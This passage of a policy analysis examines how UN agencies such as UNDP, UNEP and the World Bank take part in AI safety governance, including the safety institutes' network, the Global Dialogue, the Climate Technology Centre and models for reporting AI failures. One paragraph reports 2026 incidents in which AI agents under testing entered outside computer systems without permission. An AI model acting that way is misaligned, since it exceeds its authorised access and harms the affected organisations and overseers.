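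The lack of people with development experience may still cause problems. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records an example given in Geneva by Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys. When the company tried to match requirements from different rules automatically, it had trouble with the word "transparency". He said a developer meets the ISO requirement by being able to explain the model, whereas the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs.

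A ministry that buys a system to decide benefit claims needs to know which kind of transparency the system provides. A log of her case would have helped the widow who lost her grain ration, whereas a general explanation of the model would not. The World Bank knows such cases well and could help a committee write a requirement that covers them.

ITU's standards groups are more open to UN agencies. In July 2025, ITU started a joint initiative on AI for food systems with the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, according to IT-Online (2025). The initiative is meant to raise productivity and improve food security, so it gives these agencies a part in ITU's AI work but not in setting safety tests.

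UNEP has more influence on how AI's environmental footprint is measured. UNEP, ITU and the World Meteorological Organization held a consultation in July 2025. UNEP reported to a UN commission that participants wanted AI rules from the UN, ISO, the OECD and the engineers' association IEEE to require environmental assessment and disclosure. Seven months after the consultation, ITU approved its L.1801 standard, which is voluntary.

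That is part of what the participants asked for, but UNEP may not have been responsible for it. ITU had helped run the consultation and had been developing such methods for years, and UNEP is not among the supporters ITU lists for L.1801. UNEP can also write guidance without joining a committee. It has published advice for public bodies on buying energy-efficient data centres, which a finance ministry could put into a contract without waiting for a standard.

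Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice, with comments from around a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. An agency could comment on a draft but could not decide what went into the next one. Developers use the code's documentation form to report how much energy they used to train a model. This requirement comes from the AI Act, so legislators were responsible for getting an environmental concern into the code.

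### The AI summits

The guest list for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park included the UN, ITU and UNESCO, but not UNDP, UNEP or the World Bank. The 28 governments and the EU that signed the summit's declaration still welcomed "development-orientated" policies to help poorer countries build their AI skills. Aid donors also announced their AI programme for Africa at the summit, but separately from the talks on the most capable models.

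The agencies became more visible as the summits moved away from their original subject, safety. In Paris, where UNEP helped to launch its coalition, governments put "inclusive and sustainable" AI in the title of their statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UNDP was helping to build an AI Adoption Network to find out what stops organisations from using AI. UNDP's *Listening first* describes a progression from safety at Bletchley to "safe and scalable" adoption in New Delhi. It also mentions invitations to the summit and free computing power for the best ideas.

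Another UN project at New Delhi was the network of centres for sharing AI expertise, which then had 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Trinidad and Tobago, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The safety institutes' network had ten members, and Kenya was the only country in both. The UN's centres spread skills to more countries, but the institutes develop the test methods that people with those skills may later have to use.

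By the time of the New Delhi summit, governments were doing most of their joint technical work through the institutes' network, and the summit was no longer the best place to influence that work. UNDP's presence at the summit is therefore weak evidence that it has a role in AI safety in the narrow sense.

### The inter-agency group

Development and environmental agencies have their most secure place in the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. In 2022 the group prepared principles for the ethical use of AI in the UN system, including sustainability. But the group drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so UNEP may not have been the source of that principle. The principles also apply only to AI that UN organisations use themselves, such as a program that sorts UNDP job applications.

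The group helped to organise the Global Dialogue in July 2026. ITU coordinated the preparations, drawing on expertise from across the group, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. ITU and UNESCO were also on the Dialogue's joint secretariat with the UN's envoy for digital technology, as the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows. UNDP, UNEP and UNIDO had the smaller task of looking after individual sessions.

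### UNEP's request at the Global Dialogue

The Dialogue divided its discussions into four themes. UNIDO and UNEP led the session on AI's opportunities and implications. Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, was one of the two hosts of the session on AI divides, and he called the subject a top priority for UNDP (United Nations transcript, 2026). The UN's computing centre, disaster risk office and intellectual property agency provided facilitators for the session on safe and trustworthy AI. The fourth theme was human rights.

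Under this arrangement, development agencies led the sessions on development and other UN bodies led the session on safety, but the agencies were not shut out. A UN representative spoke in the safety session for the resident coordinators in Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Costa Rica, Eswatini and Montenegro, who lead the UN's country teams there. She called for regulators, judges and civil servants who can oversee AI, and pointed out that the UN has country teams in 162 countries and territories.

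The theme of UNEP's session at the meeting listed the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI, wording taken from the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. UNEP's Golestan Sally Radwan objected that the environment was missing. She warned against a dialogue in which "the planet is only present in the footnotes" and said she hoped to see the environment on next year's agenda, according to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*.

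Within minutes, Rasheed Khan, an AI entrepreneur who co-chaired the session, added the environment to his list of subjects for the discussion and mentioned that Radwan had raised it. But the Dialogue's overall co-chairs then identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, gaps between countries, human rights and international cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not mention the environment in its wording of any of the four.

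UNDP's concerns were better reflected in the text. The co-chairs wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which is close to what UNDP has argued. But the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, and many individual governments also wanted help with AI, so the text might have been the same without UNDP.

More UN entities were involved a year earlier. ITU organised its own AI governance dialogue with 53 of them in July 2025, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The statement's vision combined innovation, inclusion and sustainability. The environment became less prominent when the General Assembly's resolution, negotiated by diplomats, replaced ITU's broader agenda.

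Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the 2026 summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. UNEP has another chance in New York in May 2027. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* says civil society groups are pressing for a link with bodies such as the IPCC, so that AI specialists do not handle the environmental side alone.

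The clearest sign of marginalisation comes from the UN's own forum in Geneva, where UNEP made a public request and persuaded the co-chair of its session, but still did not get the environment into the headline conclusions. There is no comparable request to trace in the institutes' network.

### Countries left out are not agencies left out

The absence of development agencies is a different problem from the absence of poorer countries, though people often treat them as one. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network even though UNDP does not. Conversely, admitting the World Bank would give Senegal little influence over the network, because a country's votes at the Bank depend largely on its share of the Bank's capital.

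Even in the Geneva safety session, Costa Rica's government and the UN's coordinator in the country had separate voices. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who answers to the government, co-chaired the session. The coordinator, who answers to the UN, was one of the five for whom the UN representative spoke.

The usual evidence for the exclusion of countries is a 2024 count by a UN advisory body, which the UN AI panel cited. The advisory body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only seven had joined all of them. Bogantes Zamora repeated the figure of 118 in the Geneva safety session.

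The figure needs an update, because the Global Dialogue now gives every country a place to speak. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At most 32 of the UN's 193 members and two observer states were absent, so more than 80 of the 118 countries must have attended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports nearly 170 states, which would leave even fewer absent, and over 4,200 people, compared with CADE's 3,000.

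Interest in AI has also grown quickly. In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, compared with five in 2022. But a speech takes few resources, and a country that raises AI in New York may have no one at standards meetings.

Membership of technical forums has changed much less. The institutes' network covers 35 countries, counting all 27 EU members, which leaves 158 UN members outside. A country can now present its views on AI safety to the whole world without having any part in choosing the tests.

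Money and equipment help explain the difference. According to Bogantes Zamora, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She argued that whoever has the computing power also decides which risks and languages the evidence covers. A seat for UNDP would not change that, but a laboratory shared by several countries might.

### Why the agencies are missing

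The agencies have few people who could do the technical work. Britain's institute had the money to hire specialists in hacking, biology and model training, while UNDP's digital staff mainly advise governments. This lack of specialists explains why UNDP doesn't test whether models could help someone make biological weapons. It doesn't explain why UNDP has no seat at all, since Kenya joined without a large AI industry and sent a diplomat to the launch.

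Secrecy explains another part of the absence. On the day the network first met, the US government announced a task force to test AI for risks to national security, with members from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency, among others. These bodies will not share a model's detailed answers about a virus or a nuclear device with an international organisation whose staff come from rival countries. But the network's first joint test covered academic knowledge and languages, using a model that anyone could download, so UNDP would probably not have learned any secrets by taking part.

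The definition of safety matters more, because it determines who looks relevant. People who define safety narrowly will not think of inviting an expert on welfare payments, who would be an obvious choice under a broad definition.

Supporters of the narrow definition want to concentrate scarce specialists on harm that could be very severe. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report told the Geneva meeting that her team studies the risks from the most capable general-purpose systems in depth because the evidence on them is thinnest. She considered the report complementary to the UN panel's broader one.

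However, she also said that AI's broad effects on society and the economy might be the most significant risks, and that they were the least understood. On that view, the institutes concentrate on hacking and weapons partly because they know how to test for those risks. Song and colleagues add that a system can pass a technical test and still be unsafe where people use it, because it misunderstands local meanings and customs.

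Governments and other groups also rank the problems differently. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). An agency that works for governments will tend to adopt their priorities. A legal analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI was the recurring theme of the statements in Geneva and the one most likely to lead to commitments.

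The agencies were absent from the network before the United States opposed the UN's role, so that opposition gets too much of the blame. The network took shape in 2024, under an American government that was willing to work with the UN. In March of that year the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which every country accepted. By September 2025 the government had changed, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies.

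That opposition now makes it harder to bring the agencies in, because many of the leading companies and one of the main institutes are American. The growing division between the United States and China, discussed in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), could make this harder still. UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, joined the UN delegation to China's World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The trip was reasonable for an agency that works with China, but an American official who already distrusts the UN might disagree.

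Finally, the agencies have often preferred to work on adoption. UNDP helped build an adoption network before the New Delhi summit, when it could have asked the safety institutes for a joint project in more than one country. UNEP reports a similar gap in its own field, where environmental treaty bodies do not systematically consider how digital technology could help or cause damage.

De Croo was more cautious in Shanghai. He said the greatest risk is that AI "arrives before institutions, before trust, before skills" and before safeguards, rather than that countries fail to adopt it. He thought most countries were already adopting AI faster than they were becoming able to govern it (UNDP, 2026). This brings UNDP closer to the safety institutes' concerns, though he called for stronger national institutions and did not ask for a seat in the network.

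The narrow definition of safety and the agencies' own priorities are probably the most important of these explanations. Both were in place before the United States turned against the UN's role, and they apply even to work that is neither secret nor very technical.

### The case for a division of labour

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or training entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are a good argument for leaving the technical forums to specialists. Investigators had to reconstruct the agents' actions from long records, close the weaknesses they had used and find out whether other models would behave the same way. A development agency has neither the model access nor the specialists to do this.

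Adding participants could also do harm. An unpublished weakness in widely used software is valuable to criminals, and each person who knows about it could leak it. A larger group also takes longer to agree on a test, while developers release new models every few weeks. On this view, UNDP should help ministries use AI, UNEP should measure AI's environmental impact, and the safety institutes should test the models.

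Wider participation would not make many of the test results more accurate either. For example, UNDP's involvement in a test does not change whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and civil society groups, told the Geneva meeting that a safety standard set by a few is neither accountable nor safe. She is right about accountability, but a small group of competent testers can still write a sound test.

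The harm can spread to countries without a laboratory. Suppose a health ministry in southern Africa keeps its patient records with a foreign cloud company, and an AI agent gets into the company's systems during a test on another continent. The ministry has no institute and no seat in the network. It may learn of the incident from a newspaper, days after member governments have warned their own hospitals, and it may have no one who can tell whether the records are still correct.

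Poorer countries need help with AI evaluation, procurement standards and incident reporting, according to eTrade for all's account of the Geneva meeting. Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, a speaker there, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed AI divides. Bogantes Zamora wanted countries to agree on compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue, so that a warning written in one country can be understood in another.

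A division of labour is therefore sensible for running dangerous tests and investigating attacks, but much less so for choosing which languages and uses to test or deciding who receives a warning. Neither of those decisions requires access to confidential information about a model. The agencies are also already in contact with the ministries that would have to act on a warning, and a tester in London probably doesn't know whom to contact there.

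## Ways to give the agencies a formal role

A safety institute can send a warning to UNDP or the World Bank only if someone has agreed who receives it and what happens next. International bodies have several standard ways of giving an outside organisation a formal role, ranging from observer status to a vote. A stronger role also brings costs, duties and more governments to satisfy, so it is not always better for the agency or for safety.

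### Seven forms of participation

| Form | What the agency supplies | What it can block or change | Who pays | Who holds it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Statements and papers | Nothing directly | The agency | Its own governing body |
| Liaison with a standards committee | Experts and comments on drafts | Wording, if the committee agrees | The agency | Its own governing body |
| Advisory seat | Advice on a plan or text | Nothing, if the others ignore the advice | Usually the agency | Whoever appointed the adviser |
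| Joint working group | Staff and part of a shared text | The shared text, which it can delay | Each member | Each member's governing body |
| Implementing agency | Projects and people in countries | How a project works in practice | A fund, which adds a fee | The fund's board and the country's government |
| Host of a secretariat | Offices, staff and a director | Daily work and documents | Donors, with some help from the host | The governments that chose it |
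| Voting member | A vote and a share of the responsibility | Decisions, sometimes by itself | Varies | Its own governing body and the forum's rules |

UNEP attends the UN climate conferences as an observer. It can speak, circulate papers and talk to delegates, but it needs a government to propose its wording. Observers sometimes get more influence over a particular decision. When governments sought a host for their Climate Technology Centre in 2026, two of the ten bid evaluators represented observer groups from business and research, according to UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026).

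A liaison organization can send experts to the small group that drafts a standard, which writes most of the wording before any national body votes. UNEP has worked this way with ISO's committee on environmental management, which wrote the general standards for life cycle assessment. UNDP could do the same on the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. It would mainly need to commit an expert's time, since an international standard often takes about three years to write.

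The UN nominates a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, but the report's writers can ignore the panel's comments. Such a seat would be more useful if the writers had to answer each comment in writing, as IPCC authors do, because they couldn't overlook an awkward point about, for example, AI models giving unsafe answers in Swahili.

The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI has over 40 member organisations. It wrote the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) in about five months, which is quick for so many organisations. Working quickly was easier because the paper imposed no obligations. The paper finds that the UN system "has played a proactive role" on AI, but the group's members were assessing their own system and were unlikely to conclude otherwise.

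Since 2010, UNEP has been an implementing agency for the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for climate change. As with the ozone fund, a board approves the projects and the agency carries them out. UNEP managed 627 projects in 2024, with a combined budget of $2.79 billion, so it has plenty of experience in this role. It can't change the fund's rules, but its choice of consultant or the way it designs a course may matter more to the ministry involved than the rules do.

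Agencies seldom have a vote, but the World Bank, WHO and UNICEF each have a voting seat on the board of the vaccine alliance GAVI. GAVI also funds WHO and UNICEF, so its rules require board members to withdraw from decisions in which their organisation has an interest. If UNDP had a vote in the network of AI safety institutes, it would be unclear whose view that vote represented, because UNDP answers to governments, including several that already belong to the network.

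### How UNEP won the Climate Technology Centre

How governments chose a host for the Climate Technology Centre shows how they give an agency one of the stronger roles and how they could take it away. The centre helps developing countries choose and use technology to cut emissions or adapt to climate change. For example, a government that wants a flood warning system can ask the centre for advice, and the centre finds an organisation in its network to give that advice. UNEP says the network has nearly 1,000 institutions. Under UNEP, the centre has responded to more than 450 requests and helped 115 countries.

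UNEP first won the role of hosting the UNFCCC Climate Technology Centre in 2012. A six-person panel shortlisted three of nine candidates, according to Eco-Business' *Three applicants shortlisted as host of new UNFCCC Climate Technology Centre*. It ranked a group led by UNEP first, ahead of the GEF and Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment (IISD 2012).

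Governments reopened the competition at COP30 in November 2025 and set out the timetable and selection criteria in UNFCCC's *Review of the functions of the Climate Technology Centre* (2025). The climate secretariat received 22 bids by the March 2026 deadline, but only six contained the required information. Ten evaluators then marked each of the six pass or fail on 19 criteria in four categories: governance, technical ability, finance and the plan for running the centre. A bid needed at least 80% of the available marks in every category to reach the shortlist.

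Only two bids reached 80% in every category, one from UNEP and the other from UNIDO together with UNOPS, a UN body that manages projects for other organisations. The African Centre for Technology Studies reached 80% in three categories but fell short on governance.

The process was fairly open, since the secretariat published the two main bids and the reasons for the marks. But it favoured UNEP, which already had the job. The evaluators credited UNEP with systems already working at the centre, and found little evidence that its rival could respond as quickly in a comparable role. Six of the ten evaluators sat on the centre's advisory board, which works with UNEP regularly. They declared no conflict of interest and had to judge the bids only on their contents, but a new bidder might still have preferred other evaluators.

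None of the 19 criteria compared prices. UNEP planned to add 10.5% for programme support costs, while UNIDO and UNOPS planned to add 5.95%. The three agencies' total budgets are hard to compare because UNEP included help for countries and the other two mostly left it out.

In June 2026 governments recommended UNEP as host, and COP31 confirmed the choice in November. The term lasts five years from the day UNEP's agreement with the governments takes effect. Libnanews reports that the decision also welcomed UNEP's estimate of $106.2 million for those five years. This is a proposed budget, and the money has not been paid.

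UNEP is contributing $4.81 million, of which $1.33 million is staff time and office space and $3.35 million is money it has already secured for an Adaptation Fund programme. The remaining $125,000, about 0.1% of the budget, is UNEP's own cash. The host has to find the rest of the budget because the climate secretariat's budget doesn't include the centre, as UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* explained to bidders.

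That could be difficult. UNEP raised $117 million for the centre during its first period as host, or about $9 million a year if that period covers the 13 years or so since the centre opened. It now needs about $21 million a year. Governments also disagreed about who should pay. A June draft of the decision, published by UNFCCC, had two versions of the funding paragraph. In one, the money would come from various sources, including the host. The other called on developed countries to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" funding.

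The terms of UNEP's appointment give it a good deal of control over the Climate Technology Centre's daily work. Under the hosting agreement outlined in UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), UNEP appoints the director, who prepares the budget and serves as secretary of the advisory board. The centre reports to governments every year. Before the term ends, independent reviewers are to judge whether UNEP has carried out its duties, and governments can then renew its term twice, until the end of 2041.

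Either side can also end the agreement early. But nothing provides for existing staff to move to a new host, so governments that dismissed UNEP would have to build another office while requests kept arriving. This weakens the threat of dismissal. Governments setting up an AI secretariat could make that threat stronger by requiring the host to hand over its records, software and contacts if it lost the role.

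### Why some secretariats have influence

A secretariat can influence governments without a vote. In *Managers of Global Change* (2009), Frank Biermann, Bernd Siebenhüner and their colleagues compared nine international environmental secretariats and departments, including those of UNEP, the World Bank and the climate and ozone treaties. They found that staff made a difference mainly by supplying knowledge that changed how people understood a problem, helping negotiators reach agreement, and helping countries put agreements into practice.

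The nine bodies differed widely in influence. The nature of the problem and the skill and leadership of the staff mattered more than formal powers and budgets, which explained little of the difference. The small ozone secretariat earned governments' trust as a competent and neutral adviser. The climate secretariat kept a lower profile because emission cuts were expensive and governments watched it closely for signs that it was taking sides. It has since become more outspoken, as Stiell's appeal to data centre companies shows.

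If this pattern holds for AI, an office that collects reports on faulty benefits systems could become quite influential, because few governments have a strategic interest in such systems and most would want to know about the faults. An office that reported on the hacking abilities of American and Chinese models would probably face as much pressure as the climate secretariat did, whatever its formal powers.

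### One reporting rule, three arrangements

Suppose governments agreed that they must report serious failures of AI in public services to each other within 15 days. A failure would be serious if it badly injured someone or wrongly cut off at least 1,000 people from a service.

A company sells the same benefits system to 12 countries. After an update, the system starts to treat everyone at one address as a single household. In the first country to install the update, 3,000 people who live in shared buildings lose their payments. The other 11 governments need to know before they install it too.

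The weakest of the three arrangements uses a liaison, with UNDP only helping a standards committee to write a common form for reporting failures. The ministry collects the facts, a national regulator checks them if the country has one, and the government publishes the form on its website. Nobody is responsible for telling the other 11 governments, so their officials would have to find the form themselves, perhaps in a language they don't read. The arrangement is cheap and could start within a few years, but most warnings would never reach the other governments.

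UNDP could do more as an implementing agency. A fund might pay it to set up desks in 60 countries to collect ministries' reports of faults in AI systems. UNDP's staff would help check the reports and warn its offices in other countries, which would tell their governments. The fund would publish a summary every year. The desks would miss faults in countries without a project, including rich countries, where companies may well sell an update first. Reporting might also stop when the project's money ran out. If UNDP had recommended a faulty benefits system, its staff would have a reason to describe the fault as a local mistake.

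*International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), by Kenneth Abbott and three co-authors, describes how such indirect arrangements work. An international organisation often cannot command the people whose behaviour it wants to change, so it offers money, information or official approval to an intermediary that can reach them. UNEP did this in the late 1990s when it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for companies' sustainability reports.

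An intermediary with valuable skills is also hard to control, a difficulty the same four political scientists examined in *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020). In this example, the fund would depend on UNDP's existing staff in the countries concerned. If the agency's reports came late, the fund could hardly replace UNDP everywhere. It could hire a second agency in some of the 60 countries and compare the two, though this would cost more.

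In the third arrangement, an agency hosts a secretariat that receives reports from every government. The secretariat's staff ask the company about the fault and check whether other customers have seen it. Then they warn the other 11 governments and publish a short account. They cannot order anyone to switch the system off, so it is up to each government to act on the warning.

This is the best arrangement for getting a warning across a border, but it doesn't help if the report never arrives. The ministry may not notice the fault, or the government may prefer to keep it quiet before an election. The rule should therefore let the secretariat follow up on reports from companies, journalists and the public. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can already ask a government to verify an unofficial report of a disease outbreak, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours.

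The table tracks 160 serious failures over one year. Its figures are made up but not absurd. In the basic case, officials notice half of the failures, half of those reach a national office, and the government reports half of what the office receives. The secretariat turns 80% of the reports into warnings.

| Stage | Basic case | Perfect secretariat | Better-trained ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 160 | 160 | 160 |
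| Officials notice | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| A national office hears of it | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| The government reports it | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Other countries get a warning | 16 | 20 | 36 |

A perfect secretariat would add only four warnings. Training that raised each of the first two rates from a half to three quarters would add 20, even with the imperfect secretariat. So the choice of a host, which governments would probably argue about for years, may matter less than whether somebody helps ministries notice and report failures. UNDP is a reasonable candidate to provide that help. The figures also show why few reports would not prove that AI is working well.

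### One central body or several?

The reporting rule would work better with a single register. If Kenya and Peru reported the household fault to different registers, each report could look like an isolated mistake. This does not mean that one organisation should also set the standards, pay for training and test the models.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the history of centralised and fragmented international regimes. A central body usually has more political power, and it saves governments and campaigners from sending people to many separate meetings. Environmental treaties have no such body. When two of them overlap, neither has to defer to UNEP, and their policies can conflict. For years the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to limit greenhouse gas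 emissions.

Central bodies are also slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the 125 countries in the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries was not the only reason they took longer.

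A central body can be easier for companies to lobby because they have to win over only one organisation. But Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful companies and governments can also dominate a fragmented system, since they can afford to send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues also expect a central body to have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the countries that lead in AI are among the least likely to accept strict rules. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than none if it prevents something better.

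The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination also rejected a single governance model for all purposes. In its white paper, the board recommends continuing with a network of UN bodies that each do part of the work. It sees useful lessons in how international organisations monitor aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, but warns that AI is much more decentralised. Once people have downloaded an AI model, nobody can recall every copy the way an aviation authority can ground a plane.

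The organisations that wrote the paper would keep their AI programmes under a network but might lose them to a new central agency. This interest doesn't make their advice wrong, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who had no programmes to protect, reached a fairly similar view. For incident reports, the two works together suggest a small central register with a narrow task, alongside agencies that do other things.

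### Would a bigger role do more harm than good?

An agency that takes on AI could neglect its main purpose. UNEP's income was about $753 million in 2025, and staff cannot spend the same hours on both AI and plastic waste. A separate budget for the AI work, like the Climate Technology Centre's, would reduce this risk. But the agency would then have to raise the money, and it may approach the same donors who pay for its other work. Before accepting a role, an agency should know where most of the money for the first few years will come from.

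UN consensus is too slow for AI when it requires large political agreements, such as the one that failed at COP31. Yet governments at the same conference agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Agreement is more likely on narrow tasks, and most daily work doesn't need consensus. Governments could decide in advance what counts as a serious failure and let the secretariat send warnings without seeking their approval each time. The UN white paper also describes flexible decision-making as essential for emergencies and safety.

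Leaks are a stronger reason for caution. In March 2024 criminals stole personnel and procurement data from UNDP in an attack on computer systems at UN City in Copenhagen. A register of unfixed faults in government systems would be a more attractive target. A secretariat could hold less of this information, for instance by warning affected governments that a fault exists and leaving the technical details with the company until it has fixed the fault. But some warnings are useless without the details, and sending them to a hospital, for example, increases the risk that criminals will obtain them.

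Reports could also expose people the AI system has already harmed. For example, a record of a wrongly refused disability claim may contain a medical history. GPD and ECNL (2024), two civil society groups, want the UN to assess the effects on human rights before it creates any new AI body. Such an assessment could establish, before a register is set up, which personal details a ministry must remove.

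A new register would overlap with existing ones. The OECD already collects AI incidents from news reports, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for reporting serious incidents. A small, overworked ministry won't report the same fault three times, so the new register should accept the others' reports in a common format. Some overlap is still worth keeping because a second source can be used to check the first. Atmospheric measurements, for example, revealed unreported production of CFC-11.

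### Promoting AI and judging its safety

The most serious problem is that an agency that promotes AI may also have to judge whether it is safe. UNDP runs a hub that helps start-ups get computing power, and the World Bank lends money for digital systems. If either recommends an AI system that harms thousands of people, an honest report will embarrass the agency and perhaps reduce demand for its next project.

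Governments have separated promotion from regulation before, in nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate organisations. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to keep their nuclear regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA, which is the treaty's secretariat, still combines both purposes.

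The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination says AI requires "dual action" on both safety risks and opportunities for development. This makes sense in a ministry, where the person who helps introduce a chatbot should also insist on testing it. Ministries might also stop inviting an agency that only warned about risks, and the agency would then learn about fewer failures.

The combination is much harder to defend when the same people who promoted a system decide whether its failure was serious. The World Bank has partly solved this problem for its own projects. Since 1993, people who believe a Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to an Inspection Panel, which is independent of the Bank's managers and reports to its board. A similar panel could examine failures in AI projects, but it would depend on complaints. A farmer who loses a subsidy may not know that an AI system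 was involved or that the Bank paid for it.

UNDP and the World Bank should report failures but not decide which reports to publish. Contracts could require them to report every serious failure in their own projects to an outside register, even when the ministry objects. The World Bank could make the same duty a condition of its loans for AI systems.

### Matching the role to the work

A liaison or an advisory seat is usually enough for an agency to supply evidence. UNDP can show a standards committee how a welfare system fails without having a vote, but it has to send the same competent person for several years. The UN white paper recommends that UN organisations invest in their own AI experts, and without them even a formal seat would achieve little. An agency can join a forum as an observer first, which takes little commitment, to find out whether the forum is worth that effort.

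Decisions about compliance funding should stay with a board of governments, like the one that runs the ozone fund. The agencies can estimate costs and carry out projects, but they shouldn't vote on grants that they may receive themselves.

The role of implementing agency fits capacity building best because it uses the agencies' offices and contacts in poorer countries, which are their main advantage over a safety institute. The fund should withhold part of the fee until someone has checked, perhaps two years later, whether the trained officials can still find a fault in a test report. It should also ask the government to take over the salaries gradually, since many biosafety systems stopped when foreign funding ended.

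Measuring and reporting AI's environmental footprint would require a secretariat, and UNEP would be a plausible host. It knows the subject and has few reasons to understate the impact of data centres, although it uses AI in its own work and should stay independent of the companies in its coalition. Its bid for the Climate Technology Centre suggests that funding could be a problem. Companies or governments would have to promise regular contributions so that fundraising didn't take up the time staff need to check electricity figures.

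Reports of AI failures in public services should go to an agency that doesn't help ministries buy or introduce AI. This rules out UNDP and the World Bank, and probably ITU, which promotes the use of AI in development. The UN's disaster risk office might be more suitable, since issuing warnings is close to its usual work, but it would have to recruit people who understand AI systems. Governments could give it the role for five years, with an independent review in the fourth year that compares its register of reported failures with those found by journalists and auditors. If many were missing from the register, the reviewers should find out whether the office had ignored reports of them or never received any.
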